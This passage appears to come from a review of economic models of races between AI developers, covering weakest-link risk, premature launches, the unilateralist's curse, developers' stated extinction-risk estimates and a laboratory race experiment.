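Secrecy also does harm when developers can respond to each other repeatedly. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume firms can hide new capabilities for a fixed period before deploying them. The longer this period, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts, and the harder it is for both firms to keep to a safe pace. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so they can't respond to a rival that breaks its word.

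Emery-Xu and colleagues come closest to modelling a reckless team when they let states differ in how much they mind a disaster. They suggest that autocracies may mind less than democracies, on the grounds that democracies take more care to limit casualties in war. In their model, a democracy then chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy. This matches the careful team's replies above, but the evidence about casualties is a weak basis for predicting which governments would be reckless with AI.

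### Desperate laggards and safety research that backfires

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if capabilities are public, the race is most dangerous when the top two teams are level. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in a preliminary paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. In their model, two states gradually learn how a technology works. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a version it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The last option is the most dangerous, but a state that waits long enough learns to use the technology with no risk.

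In Stafford and colleagues' *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard waits until it has caught up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if its own technology is unlikely to succeed. But if hostility is high and the laggard has a reasonable chance of winning, it deploys before catching up. In one example, this carries an 11 percent risk of disaster at each attempt, while catching up first would have let the laggard deploy something equally capable at a risk of 1 percent. As in Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard's apparent recklessness comes from its position, so helping it to catch up would make it more careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also found that participants who had fallen behind in a laboratory version of an AI race were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

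Stafford and colleagues also show that making a technology safer can increase the overall danger. In an example with low enmity, both states avoid the most powerful version if it has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster each time they use it. Below about 17 percent, they always use it. Solving their model with these figures shows that when safety research lowers that chance from 21 to 16 percent, the probability that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4 to about 17 percent, even if the states settle on the safest equilibrium available.

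Safety research can still reduce the overall risk. Stafford and colleagues find that this is more likely when enmity is high, because hostile states may already be using the most dangerous version of the technology. The same reasoning applies to a reckless developer that would deploy its most powerful system at any level of risk. Better safety methods cannot lead it to take more risk, and any that it adopts make its launches less dangerous. The increase in risk-taking would come from its cautious rivals, who might now consider the technology safe enough to use.

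## When the least cautious developer sets the risk for all

In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a careful team can still make the world safer, because only the winner's AI is dangerous and the careful team may win. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) instead studies a contest in which every developer ends up with a working system, and the one with the fewest restraints sets the risk of disaster for all. A careful developer then gains nothing by being safer than its rivals, so it copies the most reckless one.

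Polborn begins with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Some of its physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Arthur Compton, a project leader, at first thought it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any such risk. He later said he would stop only if the chance was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Polborn calls the precision of that figure a fantasy, because it could be no more reliable than the theory behind it. The designers of a later hydrogen bomb overlooked one reaction in its fuel, and the explosion was two and a half times as large as they had calculated.

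### A limit that nobody can see

Each of N developers chooses how far to loosen the restraints on its own version of the same technology. For AI, the level of looseness x could measure how much a developer lets its system do without supervision. Disaster follows if any developer goes beyond a critical level, but nobody knows where that level is. F(x) is the probability that x is beyond it. The critical level is the same for everyone, so if the loosest system is safe, all the others are too. The risk of a shared catastrophe is therefore F at the loosest level anyone chooses.

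The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied this structure in 1983 under the name "weakest link". A sea wall protects a town only up to the height of its lowest section, however high the neighbours build theirs. Hirshleifer found that people provide more of this kind of protection than of ordinary public goods. Polborn's developers have a reason to lower the wall that Hirshleifer's did not, because looser restraints make a system stronger. If there is no disaster, developer i wins the competition with probability

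xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + x₂^α + … + x_N^α).

The number α measures how decisive an advantage is. If one of two developers is 10 percent looser than the other, it wins 57 percent of the time when α is 3 and 95 percent of the time when α is 30. When α is close to zero, the winner is almost random. The expression can also represent each developer's market share.

A developer gets π if it wins, 0 if it survives but loses, and −1 in a disaster. π is the ratio of V to L in the earlier threshold V/(V + L), so a developer with π = 0.1 considers disaster ten times as bad as winning is good. Compton's first position corresponds to π = 0. The most reckless developer is the one with the highest π, and every developer knows the others' π.

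### Why they all end at the same level

Any developer more cautious than the loosest one can raise its chance of winning by loosening its restraints a little. The risk of disaster stays the same, because the loosest developer still sets it. So the cautious developer keeps loosening until it matches the loosest one. This is true even if it cares very little about winning, as long as π is above zero.

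Now suppose all the developers are at the same level. None would tighten its restraints, because the others would keep the risk where it is and the developer that tightened would only lose ground. A developer that loosened its restraints, however, would raise the risk. Its expected payoff would rise by π times the increase in its chance of surviving and winning, and fall by the increase in the chance of disaster. Both changes in probability are the same whichever developer loosens, and only π differs. So if the developer with the highest π would rather not loosen its restraints, neither would any of the others.

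One developer's values therefore determine the risk for everyone. If all the others became twice as afraid of disaster, the risk would stay the same. Polborn notes an exception when loosening costs money, as it would if x measured investment. Developers that care much less about winning may then stop short of the leader's level, but the most eager developer still decides how far the leaders go.

### How large the risk is

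Polborn's numerical example assumes that the risk rises in a straight line as restraints loosen. Suppose every developer is at the same level, and one loosens by 1 percent. Its chance of winning rises by α(N − 1)/N² percentage points, which is 0.75 points for two developers with α = 3. The risk of disaster rises by 1 percent of its current value. A disaster costs the developer 1, plus the share of the prize it could otherwise expect, π/N. The gain and the loss balance when the probability of disaster is

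1 / [1 + (N² / (N − 1)) × (1 + π/N) / (απ)],

where π is the highest value among the developers. The figures below are simple arithmetic with this formula for two developers, using invented values.

| Value of winning, π | α | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for both | 3 | 6.7% |
| 0.1 for one, 0.5 for the other | 3 | 23% |
| 0.1 for both | 30 | 42% |
| 0.01 for both | 30 | 7% |

In the second row, the first developer is as cautious as before, but the risk it faces has more than tripled. Its expected payoff is −0.19, compared with 0.05 if both developers had kept every restraint and split the prize evenly. The reckless developer is also worse off, with an expected payoff of −0.04 instead of the 0.25 it would have had under mutual restraint.

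A decisive advantage is as dangerous as a reckless rival. The developers in the last row consider disaster a hundred times as bad as winning is good, yet they still face a 7 percent risk. Polborn shows that whatever positive value each developer places on winning, all of them drop every restraint once α is high enough. For example, if a system with no restraints carries a 30 percent risk, two developers with π = 0.1 will both build one whenever α is above 18.

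The formula doesn't include the slope of the line, which is how much danger each step of loosening adds. If safety research halved the danger at every level, the developers would loosen their restraints twice as far, and the risk would stay the same unless they ran out of restraints to drop. Stafford and colleagues found that safety research can even increase the danger.

The shape of the risk curve matters. If the risk grew with the cube of x instead of in a straight line, the first row's 6.7 percent would fall to 2.3 percent, because the last steps would be much more dangerous than the first. A sharp, known safety limit would help even more. If everyone knew that the technology was safe up to a certain limit, and that going 1 percent past it added at least 0.07 percentage points of risk, both developers in the first row would stop at the limit. Polborn's general model rules this out by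 assuming that the danger begins gradually, so somebody always goes a little too far.

All of these figures describe the safest equilibrium. Maximal recklessness is also an equilibrium, whatever the values of π and α, because a developer that keeps some restraint when the others have dropped all of theirs lowers its chance of winning and makes nobody safer. If risk is linear, every shared level between these two is an equilibrium too. Polborn cites Hirshleifer's argument that players will naturally settle on the best equilibrium. That is plausible when developers can talk and can see each other's choices, but less so when each has to guess how far the others have gone, as in a stag hunt.

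### One danger or several

Copying the reckless developer makes sense only on the assumption that all the systems share one critical level. That assumption is reasonable if the danger depends on a single fact, such as whether AI above a certain ability can be controlled at all. It is less reasonable if accidents come from a company's own carelessness, because each company would then add its own risk.

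Suppose again that π = 0.1 and α = 3, but that each system's risk is independent, and that the rival has chosen a 6.7 percent risk. Matching it would add about 6 percentage points to the chance of disaster, in exchange for an even chance at a prize a tenth as large as the loss from a disaster. The cautious developer does better by taking no risk and losing the race. The pressure to match the lowest standard is therefore strongest when all the developers' risks depend on the same unknown fact.

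Polborn also assumes that a more powerful system is useful only for beating rivals. Under that assumption, even a very reckless developer would keep every restraint if it had no competitors, because it would win the prize anyway. In practice, a company with no rivals might still loosen its controls to sell a more capable product, and a government might do so to gain power over its own citizens.

### Whether more competitors make the race safer

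In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams usually take more risk as the number of teams grows. Polborn finds instead that two competitors are the worst case and that each additional one makes the safest equilibrium safer, provided that nobody's π is above 1. In most problems of shared harm, such as pollution, each person bears a smaller part of the damage as the group grows and so causes more damage. But a fatal disaster is just as bad for each developer however many others die with it, and a slightly stronger system is less likely to decide the outcome when there are many rivals to beat.

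The effect is real in his model, but the formula exaggerates it. The formula comes from asking whether a small loosening would pay. Someone with nine rivals gains little from a small step, but could overtake all nine with a large one. With α = 30 and π = 0.1, the formula gives ten developers a 21 percent risk. At that level, a developer that loosened by a further 10 percent would raise its chance of winning from 10 to 66 percent while adding only 2 points of risk, so the level can't last. Polborn states the full condition, which covers steps of every size, but his proof about the number of competitors relies on the simpler one. Solving the full condition for π = 0.1 gives these results:

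| Developers | α = 3, formula | α = 3, full condition | α = 30, formula | α = 30, full condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 42% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 39% | 40% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32% | 38% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21% | 34% |

The risk still falls as developers join, but much more slowly when an advantage is decisive.

The limit on π also matters. A developer with π = 1 would be indifferent between losing safely and a coin toss between victory and disaster, a gamble Polborn thinks almost everyone would refuse. If developers would accept it, adding a third competitor can increase the risk of disaster. With π = 2 and α = 3, the risk rises from 43 percent with two developers to 44 percent with three.

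A more serious problem is that the comparison holds the highest π fixed while the field grows, although a larger group is more likely to include a developer with a very high π. If a third developer with π = 0.5 joins two with π = 0.1, the risk rises from 6.7 to 22 percent at α = 3. If values are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the highest averages 0.67 among two developers, 0.75 among three and 0.83 among five. The risk at those values is 27, 29 and 26 percent, so extra competitors bring almost no benefit. In a larger field they do reduce the risk, which is 20 percent with ten developers.

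If reckless developers are rare, adding competitors does harm over a wider range. Suppose each developer has a 10 percent chance of having π = 1 and otherwise has π = 0.1. The average risk is then 12 percent with two developers, 13 percent with three and 15 percent with ten. A group of ten probably includes at least one reckless developer, while a pair probably includes none.

Races with few competitors matter most for AI. Naudé and Dimitri (2018) argue in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* that only the most competitive teams will enter a winner-takes-all race that requires heavy investment, so there are unlikely ever to be many. With two to five competitors, the risk depends far more on who they are than on how many there are.

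### The same resources split among more firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, conclude that more competitors make the race more dangerous. Polborn's earlier work supports the opposite conclusion. In the 2026 model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring disaster.

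One source of the disagreement is whose carelessness counts. The firms in the 2026 model are racing to be first, whereas in Polborn's earlier model everyone finishes and the loosest system sets the risk. Changing that one rule is enough to reverse the earlier result. Suppose that only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and keep everything else, including the straight-line risk. The probability of disaster becomes

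1 / [1 + (N / (N − 1)) × (1 + π) / (απ)],

which rises with N. This variant appears in neither paper. For π = 0.1 and α = 3, it compares with the original as follows:

| Developers | The loosest system sets the risk | The winner's system sets the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 12% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 15% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 18% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 20% |

Under the new rule, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a developer with more rivals has less to lose by being less cautious. Under the original rule, a developer that is less cautious than all the others always raises the risk to itself, however many rivals it has. The original rule fits a future in which several companies deploy similar systems at about the same time, but the new rule fits better if the first sufficiently powerful system would determine the outcome.

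The two papers also treat resources differently. In Polborn's 2025 model, a developer that shows restraint gives up only strength, and each new developer brings its own full-strength system. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues keep the industry's total resources fixed, so their comparison is closer to breaking up a large company than to a new one entering with its own money. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, lets each added company keep its own computing power and finds that the effect of adding a company on each company's pace depends on how much danger the extra company adds.

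In the 2026 model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, AGI has a negative expected value for the firms, but they race anyway because staying out would not spare them a disaster, as Dziuda explains in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). The developers in Polborn's earlier model can be in the same position. In the example with a 6.7 percent risk, each expects −0.02 from the contest, which is less than if there had been no contest.

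Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer because they spend part of the increase on safety, but above the critical number of firms, it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry, and Dziuda suggests combining fewer competitors with more support for each. This advice assumes that the pool of resources is fixed and that firms that merge are no more reckless than before.

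Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can benefit from binding itself to a slower and safer course, because its competitors then slow down too. The same is true in Polborn's 2025 model. The cautious developer with π = 0.1 and its reckless rival with π = 0.5 together reach a 23 percent risk. If the cautious developer could irrevocably commit to a level with a 10 percent risk, the rival would do best to stop at about 15 percent, because it would already be winning nearly four times out of five and going further would add danger for little extra advantage. Both would be better off. But once the rival had stopped, the cautious developer would gain by loosening its own restraints to the same level, which would add no risk. The rival will therefore hold back only if it is sure that the cautious developer won't do this.

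## Launching too early: fear of losing and overconfidence about safety

The most reckless developer in Polborn's model raises the risk for everyone because it values winning more than the others do. Developers with ordinary aims can take equally large risks. One may launch an unsafe system because it fears a rival is about to launch first. Another may launch because it happens to have the lowest estimate of the danger among the developers that could launch.

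### Launching to avoid coming second

Economists usually expect uncertainty to slow investment. A firm that can't reverse an expensive decision is better off waiting until it knows more, and even two firms competing for one patent may both wait. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) asks why the United States and China are instead speeding up work on AGI while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. In his model, two players can each launch an AGI at any time, and the first launch ends the game.

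The launcher pays an investment cost I. With probability s its system is safe, and it wins a prize worth V. Otherwise there is a global disaster that costs each player D. (Tan writes π for s, but π was the value of winning in Polborn's model.) If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

- launcher: sV − (1 − s)D − I
- other player: −(1 − s)D

Safety improves with the time t that the players spend on research before the launch:

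s = 1 − e^(−λt),

where λ is the speed of learning. A system launched immediately is almost certain to cause ruin, and each year of research adds less safety than the year before.

Launching is better than coming second whenever sV > I. The cost of ruin has dropped out of the comparison, because each player suffers it whoever launches. Launching is better than a world in which nobody launches only if sV > I + (1 − s)D. The suicide region lies between the two conditions:

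I < sV < I + (1 − s)D.

Here a player launches to avoid coming second, although it expects to lose by launching and both players would be better off waiting.

Tan uses only symbols, so the numbers in the following example are invented: V = 100, I = 5 and λ = 0.25 a year.

| Earliest time at which launching is better than | Ruin costs each player 200 | Ruin costs each player 400 |
|---|---|---|
| letting the rival launch | 2.5 months (5% safe) | 2.5 months (5% safe) |
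| nobody launching, for the launcher | 4.6 years (68% safe) | 6.6 years (81% safe) |
| nobody launching, for both players together | 6.6 years (81% safe) | 9.0 years (89% safe) |

In Tan's equilibrium, a player launches after 2.5 months, with a 95 percent chance of ruin. If ruin means a loss of 200, each player then expects to lose 190. If both had waited ten years, the chance of ruin would have been 8 percent, and a player with an even chance of being first would have expected to gain 27. Doubling the loss from ruin lengthens the period in which launching is a mistake, but it doesn't delay the launch.

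The players arrive at this result by reasoning backwards. Suppose both plan to launch after ten years. Either could win for certain by launching a day earlier, with almost no loss of safety. The other foresees this and plans to launch a day before that. They repeat this reasoning until the system would be so unsafe that the prize no longer covers the cost of the investment.

In the RAND model, if the shared loss is large enough, it could be an equilibrium for both countries to hold back, because each might expect the other to do so. Tan instead assumes that the race is already under way and that a player who waits will lose it.

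### Two players, exactly alike

Tan's players are identical, but the loss from ruin would cancel out even if it were larger for one player than the other. If one loses 200 in a disaster and the other loses 2,000, each loses its own amount whoever launches, so neither amount affects the choice between launching and coming second. Tan notes that the loss also cancels out with more than two players.

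The result depends much more on how precisely the players can time a launch. Suppose they can launch on only one day a year and, if both do so, a coin toss decides who was first. With D = 200, a plan to launch together in year 5 gives each player −24 on average, while launching alone in year 4 gives −15, so each player does better by breaking the plan. A plan to launch together in year 4 gives −44, and launching alone in year 3 gives −47, so neither player moves earlier. The players can therefore wait until year 4, when the chance of ruin is 37 percent instead of 95 percent. Five players can wait only until year 3, when the chance of ruin is 47 percent, because a player that doesn't move early has only a one-in-five chance of winning. The players may still launch earlier if each expects the others to do so. In this model, a launch that takes a long time to prepare is therefore less dangerous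 than one that a developer can bring forward overnight.

A head start helps too. If one player knows that its rival can't launch for five years, it can use the time for research and launch when its system is 71 percent safe. Tan argues that inspections could similarly reassure a leader that it has time. But he warns that they could also provoke a sprint near the end of the race, when a laggard learns that the leader is almost ready and launches an unsafe system in self-defence.

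Finally, the system has to become safe enough that somebody would want to launch it even if no rival would. If research could never make it more than 60 percent safe in this example, launching would always be worse than a world without AGI. Neither player would have a later launch to prevent, so both could wait forever. As in a stag hunt, they would launch only out of fear that the other was about to.

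### The Saviour's Trap

The cost of ruin matters again when a player thinks the two systems differ in safety. Suppose it believes that its own system would be safe with probability s and its rival's with probability r. Launching is then better than coming second if

sV − I + D(s − r) > 0.

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It is positive for a player who thinks its own system is safer, and it grows with the cost of ruin. With D = 200 and I = 5, a player who thinks its system is 3 percentage points safer would launch even if the prize were worthless, to prevent its rival from launching a more dangerous one. Tan concludes that the players who worry most about catastrophe and trust their rivals least have the strongest reason to launch early.

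The same term can also discourage a player from launching. After two years of research, a player's system is 39 percent safe, and the player would rather come second if it thought its rival's system was at least 17 percentage points safer. This would happen often only if developers were unusually modest about their own work.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic told CNN that his company was a "most responsible player", according to the Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*. He may be right, and a developer that is safer than a rival about to launch reduces the danger by launching first. But two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, and at most one of them is correct. Amodei was also arguing for the whole industry to slow down, and wrote that building AI "too fast is reckless". His remark shows that a leading developer holds the belief the trap depends on, but not that this belief has caused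 an early launch.

Tan disagrees with the common expectation that a limited AI disaster would frighten developers into cooperating. Tan argues that it would raise the players' estimates of D, which either cancels out or, for would-be saviours, speeds up the race. A real accident would probably also lower their estimates of s, but in the example above that would stop a launch only if those estimates fell below 5 percent.

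Tan proposes changing the payoffs instead. A regulator could require a deposit before a launch, which the launcher would lose if its system proved unsafe. If a catastrophe costs D = 200, a deposit as large as the prize would move the earliest launch from 2.5 months to 3 years. A deposit of 2D, here four times the prize, would delay the launch until it benefits the two players combined. Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and thinks deposits are better suited to disasters that people would survive.

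The winner could also share the prize. After two years of research, the loser would need at least 44 percent of the prize to be content with coming second. An even split would remove any wish to be first, but each player would then prefer the other to pay for the launch, even once the system was safe. Both remedies need an authority that two rival states would obey, and Tan's model doesn't cover where that authority would come from.

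### When the most optimistic actor decides

Tan presents the saviour premium as a formal version of the "unilateralist's curse", but the two work differently. A saviour launches because it expects its rival to launch something worse, whereas the curse can arise without any rivalry. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each take a step that affects them all. Each acts if it judges the step worthwhile, so the most optimistic member decides for the group. In 1859, for example, many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia. One landowner, Thomas Austin, thought a few "could do little harm" and released some, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

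The mathematics resembles that of an auction in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated what it is buying. Suppose launching a system is truly worth v to the world, where v is negative. Each of N actors forms an estimate equal to v plus an independent random error, and launches if its estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, the probability that at least one actor launches is

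1 − F(−v)^N.

For example, suppose v = −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 (this arithmetic is not from the 2016 paper). One actor on its own launches 16 percent of the time. With five actors, at least one launches 58 percent of the time, and with twenty, at least one launches 97 percent of the time. None of the actors is biased, but the highest of five estimates is on average 1.16 too high. After a disaster, the actor that launched would look overconfident, even though its method was as good as the others'.

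The curse is weaker when a launch is clearly terrible. At v = −2, at least one of five actors launches only 11 percent of the time. The curse also applies when any one actor can block something good. If a safety agreement needs every developer's signature, the developer with the lowest opinion of it can block it, even if the others are right that it would help.

### Ways to lift the curse

Actors can begin by sharing their evidence and reasoning. Bostrom and colleagues expect this to help but not always to produce agreement. Sometimes the group is afraid to release the information itself.

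Even without talking to the others, an actor can allow for the fact that its decision matters only if they have all held back. It should ask what the launch is likely to be worth if its own estimate is the highest in the group. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, when true values are also spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, each of two actors should launch only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1. When four actors follow that rule, a launch worth −1 happens 9 percent of the time instead of 50, while a launch worth +1 still happens 94 percent of the time.

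The third remedy is for actors to keep their own opinions but let the group decide. They can obey existing laws, hold a majority vote, or imagine how a vote would go and follow the result. Even letting only the tallest member decide would avoid the curse, because height is unrelated to optimism. The best precedent Bostrom and colleagues give is from 1974, when American microbiologists suspended research that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed it under agreed guidelines after a conference at Asilomar, California, the following year.

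A vote requires deciding who should take part. Some organisations may be unable to launch because they judged the technology too dangerous and stopped working on it, so a vote among those still able to launch would leave out the most worried. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that a participant who intends to go ahead whatever the result should have a vote. A committed type would be such a participant, so a vote would not stop it.

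### Objections to the curse

AI developers read the same research and hire from the same universities, so their errors are probably correlated. The next table shows what happens to a launch worth −1 if half the variance in each actor's error comes from a mistake all five share.

| How the five actors decide | Independent errors | Half-shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% launch | 41% launch |
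| Majority vote | 3% | 11% |
| All act on the average estimate | 1% | 10% |

Shared errors make the curse milder, because the most optimistic actor differs less from the rest. They also make the remedies much less effective, since pooling opinions can't correct a mistake everyone has made. If the whole industry is wrong about whether it can control advanced AI, a vote among developers offers little protection.

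The actors may also want different things. A comment on the online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that the argument assumes everyone is acting for the common good. An AI company that earns money from a launch has a reason to go ahead that the rest of the world doesn't share. Suppose this private interest makes the launch look 0.5 better to each of the five actors. With independent errors, the chance that at least one launches then rises from 58 to 84 percent, and the chance that a majority votes for it rises from 3 to 17 percent. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that everyone the decision affects could have a vote. This would help here but would be much harder to organise.

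Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their principle, because people who defied the majority have often done a great deal of good. One of their examples is the RAND economist Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have left past societies with too little independent action.

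Stuart Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) offers a better way to decide when the argument applies. Armstrong, who also worked on the race model, accepts the mathematics but observes that institutions often keep the harm small. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. The curse matters most where no such checks exist, especially for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and Armstrong thought future AI would fall into all three categories.

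### What developers say about the risk

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects earlier statements from others in the industry.

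| Who | Stated risk | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | Human extinction within a decade |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | About 20% | "Doom", not further defined |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom", not further defined |

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that a roughly 10 percent risk of humanity being destroyed by the end of the decade would be unacceptable. This describes how much danger he would tolerate, not how much he thinks there is. *10% шанс AI да убие всички хора*, a Bulgarian news report from Dir.bg, reports it alongside Amodei's earlier estimate of about 25 percent that AI development goes very badly. The two men might agree about the danger, because "very badly" can include outcomes that people survive.

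The numbers from Hubinger, Amodei and Musk are closer together than the public argument suggests, and the largest disagreement is with LeCun. But the numbers describe different events over different periods, so the gaps between them don't measure how far the speakers disagree. Reporting can also confuse the periods. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's phrase "within the next decade" and then describes his estimate as a risk by 2030. Others avoid numbers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

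Shendruk objects that no data support such percentages. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who himself estimates 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone who gives a figure is "really just making a wild guess". Such guesses are poor forecasts, but they make the curse more relevant, because the most optimistic developer is likely to be further from the truth when the errors are larger.

Tan's model and the curse both depend on how dangerous particular systems are, not on an overall estimate of doom. A developer deciding whether to launch needs to know how dangerous its own next system is, and a would-be saviour also needs to know how dangerous its rival's is. None of the figures above gives these risks separately. Amodei could consistently believe that AI carries a 25 percent risk and that his own company's next launch would lower it. The danger also depends on how much time developers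 take. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, in the New Indian Express, reports Amodei's warning that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

If the curse were the main cause of early launches, we would expect the leaders of the companies building the most powerful systems to think the danger is small. Amodei and Musk say it is not. Their conduct fits Tan's account better, since a developer can think a launch is very dangerous and still prefer it to a rival's. But they might also act this way because they place a very high value on success, and public statements may differ from the estimates companies act on.

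Optimism may still play a part inside the companies. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of recklessly racing to build systems they couldn't fully control. Each time someone leaves because the work seems too dangerous, the people who remain are on average a little more optimistic, and they will decide about the next launch.

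## Experimental races: what people and language models chose

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer takes risks because it likes them, misjudges them or fears a rival. In an experiment, researchers can set the danger, tell every player what it is, and measure each player's taste for risk beforehand. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han did this with an online race between pairs of strangers, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, posted in July 2026. A month later, a larger team including both of them put language models into the same race.

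### A race for two pounds

Each participant ran an imaginary technology company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so the average length was nine rounds. Whoever had moved furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. Unsafe also paid more in every round, whatever the other player chose. Each player earned 2 units if both chose Unsafe and 1 if both chose Safe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

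Only players who won or tied could lose everything they had earned in the race. Their chance of losing it was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum risk of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six out of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of ending up with nothing. Losers kept their earnings from each round, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

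Suppose each player picks one action and keeps to it throughout. Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas then give these average earnings, in units:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe player facing a Safe one | Safe player facing an Unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10 percent risk, Unsafe earns more whatever the other player does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. The 60 and 90 percent versions are stag hunts. At 60 percent risk, a player does better with Unsafe if the opponent's chance of choosing it is above about one in three. At 90 percent risk, that chance would have to be above 97 percent. Anyone who made this calculation had a strong reason to play Safe when the risk was higher.

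### The preregistered predictions

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their hypotheses before collecting data, so they could not choose them afterwards to fit the results. They predicted that people would play safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. But people chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both versions. Allowing for sampling error, any true difference is probably smaller than 7 percentage points.

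They had also registered a prediction that people's taste for risk would affect their choices, especially at 90 percent. To measure this taste, they had each participant choose one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. The choice of gamble did not significantly predict Unsafe play in either version. If anything, people who took riskier gambles raced slightly more safely (p = 0.15). The main regression makes it unlikely that the most risk-tolerant participants chose Unsafe more than about 5 percentage points more often than the most cautious ones.

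This is the experiment's best evidence that people can behave recklessly in a race without being unusually fond of risk. But the experiment measured each person's attitude to risk with one choice between small gambles, which is a noisy measure and could hide a real link between fondness for risk and recklessness.

The researchers added the 10 percent version after people's behaviour had differed from the predictions. Participants in this version chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more often than in the other two, though only barely so after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.049 for each). But this version ran months later, and 69 percent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version and 43 percent in the 90 percent version. The difference is no longer significant once the analysis controls for nationality and other characteristics.

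### What did predict Unsafe choices

None of the findings in this part was preregistered. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after their predictions had failed, using 2,888 choices that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each circumstance changes the log odds of an Unsafe choice. The last column shows what each coefficient means for a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time.

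| Circumstance | Coefficient | p | Chance of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent has just chosen Unsafe | 0.607 | 0.002 | 65% |
| The player is one step behind | 0.296 | 0.048 | 57% |
| The player chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.217 | below 0.1 | 55% |

The first two rows describe a player who chose Safe in the previous round, and the second also assumes that the opponent did.

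The tendency to copy an opponent's Unsafe move is the strongest of these results. It is more believable than a pattern found only here because people behave similarly in many repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments. Its size is less certain, because in a second analysis that lets each pair have its own general level of Unsafe play, the coefficient falls to 0.28 and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057).

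The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is more fragile. It depends on what both players did in the previous round. Adding up the published coefficients gives the following chances for a player who is one step behind and would choose Unsafe half the time if the players were level:

| Previous round | Chance of choosing Unsafe when one step behind |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 57% |
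| The player chose Safe and the opponent Unsafe | 52% |
| The player chose Unsafe and the opponent Safe | 46% |
| Both chose Unsafe | 45% |

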